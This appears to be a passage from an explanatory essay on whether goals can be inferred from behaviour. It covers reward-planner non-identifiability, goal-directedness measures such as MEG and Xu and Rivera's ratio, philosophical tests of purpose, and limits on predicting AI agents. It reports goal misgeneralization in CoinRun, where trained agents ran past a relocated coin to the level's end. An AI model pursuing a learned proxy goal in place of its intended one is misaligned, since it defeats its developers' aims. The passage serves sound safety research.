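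This matters most for the sign reversal, because the two descriptions differ in length by only a few bits. Engineers often describe a controller as minimizing a cost instead of maximizing a reward. In a language with a built-in command for minimizing, "minimizes distance from cell 5" may be shorter than any description that uses maximizing. Engineers who use this description mean that distance is bad for the controller's purposes, but neither the behavior nor the length of the program determines that convention for reading the numbers.

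### Limiting computation or planners

Penalizing running time does little to rule out degenerate pairs, even though each contains a program for the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann consider adding the logarithm of the running time to the description length. A planner that ignores its reward function takes about as long to run as the policy, so this penalty hardly affects it. The greedy planner has to run the policy once for each available action, but with three actions that adds only log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits. Even if the penalty is the running time itself, a planner that can read the reward function's source code could detect an indicator function and run the policy just once.

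Limiting the length of only the planner or only the reward function doesn't help either, because a reward of zero is as short as a reward function can be and the greedy planner is about as short as a planner can be. A contrived pair can still meet a requirement that the two be of similar length by ignoring rewards in some situations and using an indicator function in others.

Restricting how badly the planner may perform is more effective. In Kosoy's formula, a utility function scores well only if few random policies do as well on it as the agent. Suppose the seeker's goal is to avoid cell 5. All 108 policies do at least as well as the seeker at this, so its success has a rarity of zero. Naming the cell takes 2.3 bits, so this goal scores −2.3, while the goal of being in cell 5 scores 4.4.

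*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* accepts that there is no canonical way to ascribe a utility function to a rock, but Kosoy expects the choice of description language to matter much less for a highly capable agent.

But the formula's answer depends on the assumption that the agent is good at getting what it wants, which is similar to the principle of charity that philosophers recommend for interpreting speech. This assumption is sensible for a chess program but less safe for the coffee drinker, who is very good at obtaining coffee but may want to quit and be very bad at it.

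### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need normative assumptions about what an agent is likely to want or what counts as acting rationally. *Normative assumptions* defines them as assumptions that distinguish between pairs that produce the same policy. One example is the assumption that people's stated regrets are accurate. If the coffee drinker says every evening that she wishes she had drunk less, an observer who makes this assumption will count the coffee as a mistake. Without it, her complaint is just more behavior, which is consistent with any goal given a suitable planner. The assumption can be wrong, since people sometimes lie about what they want.

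People already make assumptions like these about one another, and often the same ones. Almost everyone regards the effect of social security numbers on the prices people offer as a bias, and few would suggest that people with high numbers enjoy chocolate more. In *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information*, Armstrong (2021) has a person bid for milk chocolate labeled "sweet" or dark chocolate labeled "sour." The person might bid more for the milk chocolate because they prefer it, or because they prefer dark chocolate but are easily swayed by labels.

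Looking inside the agent can help identify its goal. In another of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice calls in a poker game with a full house that loses only if Bob has four tens. She may want to win the money and be relying on the odds, which favor her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and be judging from his confidence that he has the stronger hand. If her program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above one half, she seems to want the money. If it estimates that chance from Bob's manner and calls when it is *below* one half, she seems to want Bob to win. But this evidence is only as good as our reasons for thinking that a variable called "chance of winning" represents her chance of winning, and a human brain has no labeled variables.

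Another option is to observe the planner working on goals that the observer already knows. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a model to infer rewards directly from behavior, using examples of behavior paired with the correct rewards. The demonstrations can be arbitrarily bad, as long as new ones are bad in the same way as those in the training data. On simulated robot tasks, the method inferred rewards about as accurately as the demonstrations allowed. However, someone has to know the correct rewards for the training examples, because behavior alone doesn't reveal them. Assuming a planner instead is risky. Schwarzer and colleagues cite a proof that when actions vary continuously, arbitrarily small errors in the assumed planner can cause almost arbitrarily large errors in the inferred rewards.

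### Having a goal and having a particular goal

In the row of a hundred cells, a table of the seeker's moves takes 157 bits, while the intended pair and all its rivals take fewer than 120. The rivals are short only because each contains the program that finds the way to the target cell. Even the pair with zero reward contains it, in its planner. An observer can therefore conclude that the seeker's policy is organized around a target, whichever pair she prefers. She has no reason to conclude this about the twitching robot, because mentioning a target doesn't shorten the description of its policy.

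So compression may show that a system has a goal without showing which goal it has. A commenter on *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* suggests that a machine might infer that people who drink a lot of coffee would rather drink less but can't, and help them cut down. In the commenter's second example, the machine might observe that people who try heroin then act as though they want more, and infer that everyone else is abstaining by mistake. In both cases the machine is right that people have goals and correctly predicts what they will do.

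## Can goal-directedness be measured without becoming trivial?

Measuring how strongly a system's behavior is directed toward a given goal may be easier than deciding which goal the system has. Such a measure gives a number instead of a yes or no, so it can still be informative even if every policy maximizes some utility function, provided that it doesn't give every policy a high score.

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, Matt MacDermott, James Fox, Francesco Belardinelli and Tom Everitt propose maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which measures how much attributing a goal to a system helps to predict its behavior. The measure builds on Dennett's intentional stance.

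### Scoring a mouse

A mouse stands in the middle of a grid. Cheese lies to its left or right with equal probability, and the mouse can tell which side it is on. The mouse moves toward the cheese with probability 0.8 and the other way with probability 0.2. The score takes four steps to work out.

1. Choose a decision variable and a target variable. Here the decision is the mouse's move, and the target is whether it gets the cheese. Let the utility be 1 if it does and −1 if it doesn't.
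2. Find the levels of success that are possible. A mouse's expected utility can be anything from −1 to 1, and this mouse gets 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.
3. For each level, find the most random policy that reaches it. Many policies average 0.6. One mouse might always find the cheese on the left but only 60% of the time on the right. The most random policy with that average heads for the cheese with probability 0.8 on both sides. Using it means assuming nothing about the mouse except how well it does.
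4. See which of these policies best predicts the real mouse, and compare it with a coin toss.

A prediction's score is the natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the mouse's actual move. The best predictor is the policy with probability 0.8, which scores 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50 on average. A coin toss scores ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. If the mouse always headed for the cheese, the best predictor would always be right and score 0, so the mouse's MEG would be 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two moves.

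In every policy in the third step, the mouse heads for the cheese with probability e^β/(e^β + e^−β), where β measures how reliably the mouse does what is best for it. This probability is 0.5 at β = 0 and 0.8 at β = ln 2, and it approaches 1 as β grows. Longer tasks need more calculation but still only one β. A computer raises β while the real system does better than the model and lowers it while the system does worse, until the two are equally successful. The score therefore measures how well someone could predict the system from only its goal and average success.

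The score can also measure evidence. Over ten independent trials, the mouse's score adds up to about 1.9, so its behavior is typically about seven times as probable under the cheese hypothesis as under coin tossing. For a perfectly reliable mouse, the ratio is 1,024.

MEG is never negative, and it is at most the sum of the logarithms of the number of options at each of the system's decisions. A system reaches this maximum if its policy is the only optimal one. Bigger tasks allow higher scores, so raw scores from tasks of different sizes are hard to compare. For example, the 80% mouse scores 0.77 over four rounds, which is higher than a perfect mouse's score over one round.

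The score is zero for anything the system can't affect, so the twitching robot that never floods a city scores zero for avoiding floods. Every policy available to it avoids floods equally well, so the most random one picks actions purely by chance. The hypothesis that the robot is trying to avoid floods therefore predicts its twitches no better than chance.

Doubling every utility, or adding a constant to each, leaves the score unchanged. Simpler methods lack this property. If β is fixed at 1, for example, the prediction for a mouse that always gets the cheese scores −0.13, and doubling the utilities raises the score to −0.018, though the mouse has not changed.

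Multiplying the utilities by −1 doesn't change the score either, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by saying that they are measuring how unlikely it is that the mouse behaved this way by accident. They also suggest making the score negative when a system does worse than chance. This fix assumes a mouse that avoids cheese doesn't want it, much as Kosoy's formula assumes an agent is good at getting what it wants.

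### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tried MEG in CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, but a cliff runs along the top row between them. At each step, wind has a 30% chance of carrying the agent one square further up than its move would take it. The reward is 10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 everywhere else.

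They gave each policy two scores. One was for the reward in the environment. The other was the highest score they could find for any reward that a small neural network could compute from the agent's square. In one experiment they extended the goal to cover up to four squares and scored the optimal policy each time:

| Squares in the goal | Score for the real reward | Highest score found |
|---|---|---|
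| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

More policies do well when the goal is larger, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to. This explains why the scores for the real reward fall, although not why they rise slightly at the end. The highest score found stays up because the optimal policy heads for the nearest goal squares, and a reward for those squares alone predicts its route better. (In the first row, the highest score found is lower than the score for the real reward because the search can miss the best reward function. It gives only a lower bound.)

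The last row makes it hard to infer the agent's goal from these scores. The experimenters computed that policy from a reward for all four squares, but a narrower reward they had not used scores almost twice as high.

The other experiment tested agents that sometimes move at random. An agent that does so a tenth of the time scores only 2.4 for the real reward, while the highest score found is 26.1. With random moves half the time, the two scores are 0.20 and 2.9, and with random moves 90% of the time both are below 0.1. Both should fall, since an agent that moves at random isn't pursuing anything. But the drop for the real reward is very steep, given that a faultless policy scored 37.8 with a one-square goal. This is probably due to the kind of mistake the agent makes. MEG's models of behavior make a mistake less often when it would lose more reward, whereas this agent slips as often beside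 the cliff as anywhere else. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, MEG assumes a particular planner, so a system with a different planner can score low for the goal it really has.

### Measuring a system against its own actions

MEG also needs a target variable, and a bad choice makes the measure trivial. If nobody knows the utility function, one can take the highest score over every utility function on the target. The table does this for five mice and three possible targets:

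| Mouse | Whether it gets the cheese | Its move | Its move and the cheese's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always heads for the cheese | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Heads for it with probability 0.8 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Always runs from it | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Always goes left | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Tosses a coin | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last column, every mouse with a deterministic policy gets the maximum score, with its own indicator function as the utility function. For a mouse that acts partly at random, the logarithmic reward from the entropy construction reproduces its policy exactly, and the score equals ln 2 minus the policy's entropy. The score therefore measures only how little the mouse randomizes, regardless of its goals. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge the problem and point out that measuring a language model against the text it produces would not be very informative.

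They defend against this by leaving the system's actions out of the target, for instance by using only states. This is the same restriction to outcomes as before, but it works better with a graded score. Suppose that reward in the five-cell row depends only on the cell and not on the step. The seeker then gets the maximum score. A reward for being in cells 2 and 3 predicts that the oscillator will remain in those two cells, but not whether it will move or stay at each step. Each of its moves therefore gets a probability of one half, and it scores ln 3 − ln 2 = 0.41 per step out of a possible ln 3 = 1.10. No other fixed reward on cells gives it a higher score over a long run.

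However, the definition allows any utility function on several target variables at once, and these could include the agent's cell at every step. In the five-cell row, the sequence of cells reveals every move, so a utility function on whole sequences gives the oscillator the maximum too. Whoever applies the measure therefore has to limit the utility functions as well as leave out actions. In CliffWorld, for example, a single function scored the agent's square at every step. MacDermott and colleagues mention penalizing complicated utility functions as an alternative, which is closer to what *Agents and Devices* does.

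They also prove that if a system's decisions can affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, the system scores at least as high for the earlier outcome. In such a system, an agent that is goal-directed about next week must also be goal-directed about tomorrow. This helps an observer who can't wait a week. But it also makes the choice of target delicate, because moving the target closer to the action never lowers the score, and the closest possible target is the action itself together with what the agent saw.

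### Counting the rewards that a policy fits

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, take a different approach that doesn't require naming a goal at all. Some policies are optimal for far more reward functions than others. They compare two ways of generating a policy. One is to draw a policy at random. The other is to draw a reward function at random and then solve for a policy that is optimal for it. A policy's goal-directedness is the ratio

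G = P(policy | random reward) / P(policy | random policy).

In the five-cell row, if reward depends only on the cell and γ is very close to 1, the best policy is to go straight to the cell with the highest reward and stay there. Each cell has a one-in-five chance of having the highest reward, so the seeker is optimal for a fifth of all reward functions. A policy drawn directly at random has a 1 in 108 chance of being the seeker, so the seeker's G is 108/5 = 21.6. The oscillator is never optimal except in exact ties, which random draws almost never produce, so its G is 0.

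If rewards are assigned to moves instead of cells, every policy has a G above zero. An indicator function that gives 1 for a policy's moves and 0 for all others makes that policy strictly optimal, and the policy remains strictly optimal if the function changes slightly. Each policy is therefore optimal for at least a small share of the possible reward functions. The objection that any behavior maximizes some utility function is correct here, but G still distinguishes between policies because it depends on the size of that share.

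For realistic problems nobody can count all the reward functions, so Xu and Rivera estimate G with a classifier. They generate a pool of policies, half by each method, and train the classifier to identify which method produced a given policy. If it gives a probability p that the policy came from a random reward, then G = p/(1 − p). They tested this on 10,000 randomly generated worlds with ten states and four actions each. The most useful feature was how often a policy stays where it is, which optimal policies do less often than random ones. In the five-cell row, too, the 108 policies stay put in two cells on average, while the seeker does so in one.

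Because an indicator function has to specify a reward for nearly everything, Xu and Rivera also consider drawing only sparse rewards, which are nonzero for just a few states or moves. They treat sparsity as a rough form of simplicity. They also apply the idea to language models, using the models' internal activations.

Kosoy's formula is based on finding a reward on which few policies do as well as the agent. Xu and Rivera instead look for policies that are optimal for many rewards. This helps test whether a training method tends to produce goal-directed systems, but it is less useful for judging a particular system. All five policies that go straight to one cell have the same G, so G doesn't identify which cell the agent is after. An agent that wanted something peculiar, such as to alternate between two cells forever, would score low because few random rewards favor that. The score also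 depends on the distribution from which the rewards are drawn, and no distribution is obviously right.

### Is any such measure objective?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard argue that no measure of goal-directedness is objective. Some of their cases involve goals that the system can't influence, such as the mouse in a grid without cheese. MEG gives that mouse a score of zero however it moves. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest possible score there, so every way of moving is equally goal-directed toward cheese. They are right about the highest score, but a score of zero means that the behavior provides no evidence of a goal, and it seems correct that no behavior in an empty grid could provide any. The same answer applies to their stone that craves cheese but can't move, and to their mouse that falls into a black hole whichever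 way it goes. Both may have strong desires that MEG can't detect, and MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that a lack of evidence doesn't show the lack of a goal.

Granularity is a more serious problem. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry? Would it still come if it could only eat the cheese later? Rajcic and Søgaard ask how to tell whether a goal is described by a list of conditions or by the same list plus one more. If all the cheese in the grid is yellow and nothing else is, "get cheese" and "get something yellow" have the same MEG for every possible mouse. When two descriptions do pick out different things, the wrong one may score higher, as happened with the four-square goal in CliffWorld. An experimenter can separate cheese from yellow things by adding yellow soap to the grid, but there will always be other descriptions that she hasn't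 separated.

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion about agency in general. They argue that whether something is an agent depends on where the observer draws its boundary, which variables she uses, and what she counts as a meaningful goal and as adapting. They call these choices a reference frame and regard them as arbitrary. Without a rule for excluding meaningless goals, a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone who sees it that it is a rock.

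Two people who agree on the decisions, targets, utility functions and environment will still calculate the same MEG, so the measurements aren't a matter of opinion. A train's speed also depends on a frame of reference, but people who agree on the frame will measure the same speed. *The Veto Variable* (2026) makes roughly this reply, arguing that the measure makes an interpretation explicit and relative to the candidate goals. But physicists can convert a speed exactly from one frame to another. The closest thing MEG has is the theorem about earlier and later outcomes, which gives only an inequality and only for some pairs of targets. Rajcic and Søgaard are therefore right that a score by itself doesn't describe the system. They would accept such measures as practical tools if people state the assumptions, which is close to how MacDermott and colleagues present MEG.

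One of those assumptions concerns what the system believes. MEG uses the real effects of actions, which may differ from the effects the system expects. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, imagines a pizza drone whose map mislabels a highway as the delivery address. The drone would score highly for the goal of reaching the highway and poorly for the goal of delivering pizza. Levine notes that many combinations of a goal and a world model fit the same behavior, and thinks neither concept has been precisely defined yet. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, therefore supplement behavioral tests with probes of what a language model represents internally.

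Looking for goals inside a system is also difficult. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, since very different weights can implement the same goal. The experiment doesn't support a conclusion that strong. They describe the networks as linear, so multiplying the layers together should give each network's boundary between its two categories, which presumably differs between the tasks. The weights would then contain the information in a form the classifiers didn't detect.

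Rajcic and Søgaard also add a second mouse that wants the same cheese. The first mouse might now walk away from the cheese as a bluff, and its best move depends on what the other mouse expects it to do. MEG treats everything outside the system as a fixed environment, so a score calculated with the second mouse's policy held constant applies only against that policy. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) uses a framework for several agents, in which an agent must respond optimally to each possible context, including each policy the others might follow. The paper notes that attributing a constant utility to something produces no false predictions but no informative ones either.

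Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its behavior differs between at least two contexts. This excludes a broken thermostat, described by Abel and colleagues, that sets the room to 20° in every context. If each setting produces a different temperature, always choosing 20° is the only optimal policy for a utility function that rewards a 20° room, so the thermostat gets the maximum MEG even though the target is an outcome and not an action. But a thermostat that changed its setting haphazardly from one context to the next would count as non-trivial, since every response is optimal when utility is constant, so the definition still needs a rule about which utility functions to allow.

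## Does the goal predict what the system does in new situations?

Someone could describe the lectern in a lecture room as a perfectly rational agent that believes it stands at the center of the civilized world and wants above all to remain there. This description correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, so Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, uses it to ask whether his intentional stance excludes anything. He answers that the description gives us no predictive power we did not already have, because we knew the lectern would do nothing and chose its beliefs and desires to match.

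This suggests a general test for goal attributions. An observer chooses a goal based on one set of observations, predicts what a system with that goal would do in situations she didn't use to choose it, and checks whether the system does it. The attribution is informative if it lets her predict better than she could without it. Suppose porters carry the lectern into the corridor. If it wanted to be in the lecture room, it should try to get back, but it just stands there. Someone could reply that the lectern now believes the corridor is the center of the civilized world, but nobody would have attributed that belief to it before the porters moved it.

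The philosopher Robert Nozick objected that Martians who knew enough physics could predict people particle by particle. Attributing desires to people would then give the Martians no extra predictive power, so from their point of view people might be like the lectern. Dennett replies that even if the Martians calculated exactly how a stockbroker moves his fingers when he orders 500 shares, they would miss that many other movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. Someone who knows only that he wants the shares can predict the order without predicting the movements. A fair comparison therefore has to count how much information each prediction requires, as Dennett later did in *Real Patterns*. The Martians need a vast amount to predict the stockbroker. For the lectern, "heavy furniture stays where people put it" is as short as any story about its desires,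 and it also predicts that the lectern will stay in the corridor if someone moves it there.

### Two more cells

Suppose a charger has always stood in cell 5 of the five-cell row. "Reach cell 5," "reach the right end" and "reach the charger" then describe the seeker equally well, and watching it longer in that row won't distinguish them. Now suppose we add cells 6 and 7 on the right and move the charger to cell 2.

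| Description | Starting in cell 5 | Starting in cell 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach cell 5 | Stays | Goes left to cell 5 |
| Reach the right end | Goes right to cell 7 | Stays |
| Reach the charger | Goes left to cell 2 | Goes left to cell 2 |
| The seeker's indicator function | Stays | No prediction |

The agent's first move from cell 5 distinguishes the three goals. The indicator utility function still rewards staying in cell 5, if we count that as the same situation as before, but it assigns no value to any move in cells 6 and 7. The agent has three moves in cell 6 but only two in cell 7, because it can't step right from the end of the row. That makes 3 × 2 = 6 ways to fill in the missing moves, and all six fit everything the seeker did in the old row.

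Forecasting from an assumed goal can also do worse than guessing. Suppose there are three possible moves, and the observer gives a probability of 0.9 to the one her chosen goal recommends and 0.05 to each of the others. Guessing would give each move a probability of one third. Every correct forecast then gains log₂(0.9 × 3) ≈ 1.4 bits over guessing, and every wrong one loses about 2.7. MEG never falls below zero because it adjusts the agent's assumed reliability after the behavior is known. An observer who forecasts in advance can't make that adjustment, so her score can be negative.

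If the agent goes to cell 7, though, that doesn't show that it has a goal, because the reflex "step right if you can, otherwise stay" would also take it there. Distinguishing the goal from the reflex requires a different kind of change.

### Persistence and plasticity

Researchers looked for signs of purpose in changing circumstances well before anyone worried about the goals of AI systems. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) called behavior purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal." They defined a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation in space or time to something else. They admitted that "may be interpreted" was vague, but denied that every machine was purposeful. A clock runs in an orderly way but not toward any final condition, and a gun has no built-in purpose because someone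 can fire it at random. A torpedo that seeks its target does have a built-in purpose.

The torpedo works by negative feedback, meaning signals from the target correct its course whenever it strays. So if the ship turns, we should expect the torpedo to turn too, while a shell from a gun will still go where the gunner aimed it. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought that all purposeful behavior needs such signals at some point, though not necessarily throughout. For example, a frog's strike at a fly is so fast that its nerves probably have no time to correct it.

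The philosopher Richard Taylor objected to almost all of this in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950). He noted that the definition of behavior was already too broad because it covered any change in an object relative to its surroundings, so a motionless object would be behaving if the things around it moved. He also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate thing without tacitly bringing in human purposes.

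Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor's objections in *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*. In an example quoted in *The Engineering of Purpose*, they described a car following a man along a road in order to run him down, and asked what important difference it would make to an analysis of the car's behavior if sensors and mechanical controls were driving it instead of a person. It would presumably make little difference, since either car would swerve after the man if he jumped aside. But Taylor's doubt about picking out the goal remains, because a car meant only to stay close behind the man would swerve in the same way. An onlooker could distinguish it from a car meant to hit him only when one of them braked.

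Later philosophers tried to state the signs of purpose more exactly. Richard Braithwaite emphasized plasticity, the ability to reach the same goal from different starting points and by different routes. Ernest Nagel combined plasticity with persistence, the ability of a system to make internal adjustments that keep it on course when something disturbs it. Nagel's standard example, according to Okasha's *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022), was the way the human body keeps the water content of the blood at about 90%.

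The seeker has both properties. It reaches cell 5 from anywhere, and if someone moves it back to cell 2, it heads for cell 5 again. But the oscillator has them too, because it returns to cells 2 and 3 wherever one puts it. A marble in a bowl also has them, because it rolls to the bottom from any point on the side and rolls back after a push. Nagel added a further condition, which Okasha finds somewhat obscure, to exclude things that merely follow a simple physical law.

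Suppose the marble is in a bowl with two hollows separated by a ridge. It will settle in a shallow hollow even if there is a deeper one on the other side. Something that was trying to get as low as possible, and could climb, would cross the ridge. We would therefore be wrong about where the marble stops if we assumed that it wants to reach the lowest point. We can predict this correctly, without mentioning a goal, by saying that it rolls downhill until it can't.

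Okasha also argues that definitions of this kind don't settle which goal a process has, and that they have trouble with goals that no longer exist. For example, a salmon may head for a home stream that has dried up, so signals from the stream can't be guiding it. He concludes that a system's actual behavior falls far short of settling what its goal is. He thinks it might help to consider how the system would behave in other circumstances, but he would rather look for an inner state that represents the goal.

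Experiments can at least reduce the number of candidate goals. Okasha discusses the philosopher Larry Wright's example of freshwater plankton, which move up and down in the water over the course of a day. Sunlight and oxygen normally vary together, so the plankton might be keeping either of them constant. Wright answered that they are keeping the light constant, and that experiments with artificial lamps can show this. Okasha corrects some of the biology and thinks the evolutionary benefit is probably something else, such as avoiding predators. This doesn't undermine the method, because what the plankton respond to is a separate question from why the response evolved.

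### Changing what an action does

Okasha describes two conditions that the psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed for distinguishing goal-directed behavior from habit in animals. Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for food. The first condition is that the rat stops pressing if the experimenter makes the food unattractive to it. If it keeps pressing, the pressing is a habit. The second is that if a different action now produces the food, the rat can learn to perform that action instead. Dickinson argues that rats meet both conditions. Okasha thinks the second is too strict, because an animal might act on something like beliefs and desires without being able to learn which actions cause which results.

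The hunting spider *Portia* shows why such interventions are worth doing. It makes long detours around obstacles, losing sight of its prey on the way, and seems to survey the ground before it sets out. Experiments showed that it chooses its direction at each moment by a simple rule about the horizontal lines in its field of view, even though its behavior looks like planning. Someone who believed that it planned its route would presumably expect it to reach its prey even where following those lines doesn't lead there.

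*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) defines an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions affected the world differently, which is much like Dickinson's condition about the lever. Suppose we reverse the seeker's controls, so that the command that previously moved it right moves it left. An agent that wants to reach the right end will switch commands if it finds out about the change, while the reflex will keep issuing the old command and end up in cell 1.

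Their method uses a causal diagram containing the system's decision and the outcomes that decision may influence, such as where the seeker ends up and whether it gets charged. Each of these has a second variable for the mechanism that determines it. For the seeker, the mechanisms are its policy, how the controls work and where the charger stands. An experimenter changes one mechanism at a time and checks whether the policy changes in response. The seeker may care about an outcome only because of what it leads to, so the experimenter also cuts off the outcome's further effects. If the policy still responds to the charger's position when being charged leads to nothing else, the seeker wants to be charged for its own sake.

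This definition excludes the kind of system that an indicator utility function describes. The indicator function rewards the same commands whatever their effects, so a system that maximized it would have no reason to change them when the controls were reversed. The twitching robot and the lectern wouldn't change what they do either.

The result depends on whether the system has a chance to adapt. A neural network that has finished training may keep giving the same commands after someone reverses its controls. If its developers had reversed them before training, it would have learned the opposite commands. So the network together with its training process may be an agent by this definition even if the finished network is not. I don't think this is a flaw, but the claim "this system is an agent" is incomplete until someone specifies which changes the system gets to learn about.

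### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes a well-known early experiment much like moving the charger. The researchers trained small neural networks to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles and enemies. The agents were rewarded for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers then placed the coin elsewhere, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level, still getting over the obstacles competently.

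In the training levels, the agents' behavior fitted "get the coin" and "reach the end of the level" equally well, so any measure based on those levels alone would have given the two goals the same score, as MEG did for cheese and yellow things. Before this test, the case that the agents wanted the coin must still have looked strong, because the coin was the only thing that had ever earned them a reward.

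The agents kept their skills in the new levels, so the test is evidence that their goal was the end of the level rather than the coin. If they had fallen into the first pit, we would probably have concluded that they couldn't cope with the new levels, and we would have learned little about their goal. The test doesn't show whether they represented the end as a destination or had simply learned to keep running right. Langosco and colleagues also found that the failure became much rarer if the coin was somewhere else in even a small percentage of the training levels. This is to be expected, since those were the only levels in which going for the coin and going to the end earned different rewards.

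### When the goal is known but the beliefs are not

What a system does also depends on what it expects its actions to achieve, so an observer who has identified its goal correctly may still be unable to predict its behavior. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how much an observer can conclude about what an AI system will do after its environment changes. They assume that the system maximizes expected utility according to its own model of the world, that this model is right about the effects of every decision in the environment where the observer watched it, and that the observer has records of the utility it obtained.

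Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. During training, 40% of patients have blood pressure at a certain level. All of them recover with A, and half recover with B. Across all patients, 60% recover with A and 40% with B, so the AI prefers A. Doctors want to use the AI for people who take a second drug that puts everyone's blood pressure at that level.

The AI may not go on preferring A, because the other 60% of patients had a different blood pressure during training, and the records don't show how either treatment would work for them at the new level. Bellot and colleagues give two world models that agree on everything in the records. In one, A would now cure 80% of patients and B 20%. In the other, A would cure 40% and B 80%. The AI could have either model, and its behavior in training would not reveal which.

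In this example, the recovery rate that the AI expects from A minus the rate it expects from B lies between −0.4 and 0.8. The 40% of patients whose response is known contribute 0.4 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.2 to this difference. The other 60% could add as much as 0.6, if all of them would recover with A and none with B, or subtract as much as 0.6, if the reverse is true. Since the difference could be negative or positive, the observer can't rule out either treatment.

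The same calculation gives a rough rule for cases like this one, in which the treatment doesn't affect blood pressure and utility runs from 0 to 1. If a fraction p of the training cases already met the new condition, they contribute at most p to the difference, and the remaining cases could subtract as much as 1 − p. The observer can therefore rule out a decision only if p is more than one half, however clear the evidence is from the cases that met the condition.

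Other assumptions make the limits wider or narrower. Bellot and colleagues prove that watching the AI succeed in several environments can narrow them. Past behavior doesn't rule out any decision if the AI learns that something about blood pressure has changed but not what, or if the observer knows nothing about how the AI's utility relates to the one in her records. If she knows only that at least 90% of recorded recoveries also count as successes by the AI's standard, the limits in the example become −0.64 and 0.82.

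These results concern what the observer can *prove*. They allow for every world model that fits the records, including ones in which a patient's response to treatment reverses for no apparent reason. She would consider some of these models much less likely than others, and she might be right to expect the AI to keep choosing A. But that expectation depends on her judgment about which models are plausible, just as inferring a goal depended on judging which planners are plausible.

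### Success at many goals

An observer can learn much more about a system's model of the world if she can give it different goals. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) study agents that receive a goal as an input, such as "reach this state, then that one," and choose their actions accordingly. They assume that the environment is finite, that the agent can observe it fully, that its rules don't change, and that every state can be reached from every other. They also assume that for every goal of at most n steps, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

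They prove that the agent's policy then reveals how the environment works. Let P be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. An observer who knows only the policy can calculate an estimate of P whose error is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

If P is 0.5 and the agent does at least half as well as possible on goals of up to 101 steps, the error is at most √(0.5/50) = 0.1. With longer goals, the observer can get as close to the true probability as she likes, even if the agent often fails.

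The proof works by offering the agent a choice. Suppose the observer wants to know how often a step onto an icy cell succeeds. She can give the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways: the step succeeds more than 30 times in 100 attempts, or it succeeds at most 30 times. The agent has to show by an early action which alternative it is pursuing, and a competent agent will usually pursue the likelier one. The observer repeats this with 31, 32 and so on until the agent switches to the other alternative. The number at which it switches, divided by 100, is close to the true frequency.

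Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent pursues only goals about the very next state, you can't usefully narrow down the probabilities that its actions lead to particular states from its policy, even if that policy is perfect. To choose the action most likely to produce a certain state, the agent needs to know which action is best, but not how likely that action is to succeed.

They contrast their result with inverse reinforcement learning, in which the observer knows how the world works and infers the goal. Here she knows the goals and infers the world model. This avoids part of the difficulty that Armstrong and Mindermann described, because she sees what the agent does for many goals that she chose, instead of one policy for one unknown goal. If the agent achieves most of these goals, she has good evidence that it can pursue goals, since no fixed list of moves would work for all of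 them. However, she has learned how it pursues the goals she gives it, and it might still pursue one of its own when she gives it none. The model she recovers also describes the environment in which the agent succeeded, so she may still not know what the agent expects if that environment changes.

### How new is new?

An observer can explain any behavior in a new situation after seeing it. Suppose the agent in the seven-cell row walks to cell 6 and stops. None of the three goals predicted this, but "reach cell 6" fits perfectly. There are seven goals of this form, one for each cell where the agent might stop. Naming one takes log₂ 7 ≈ 2.8 bits, the same as recording where the agent stopped, so the goal does not yet shorten the description. The observer may still propose it if she then uses it to predict something else, such as what the agent will do in a row of eight cells.

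The indicator function can also pass this test if the new situations are much like the old ones. An observer who knows the seeker's whole policy in the five-cell row can write down its indicator function today and use it to predict every move the seeker makes there tomorrow. No goal attribution works everywhere. Dennett remarks that to predict an alarm clock full of liquid helium, we have to forget what it was designed to do and rely on physics. But if the observer can decide afterwards which situations count, she can dismiss any failed prediction as outside the intended range.

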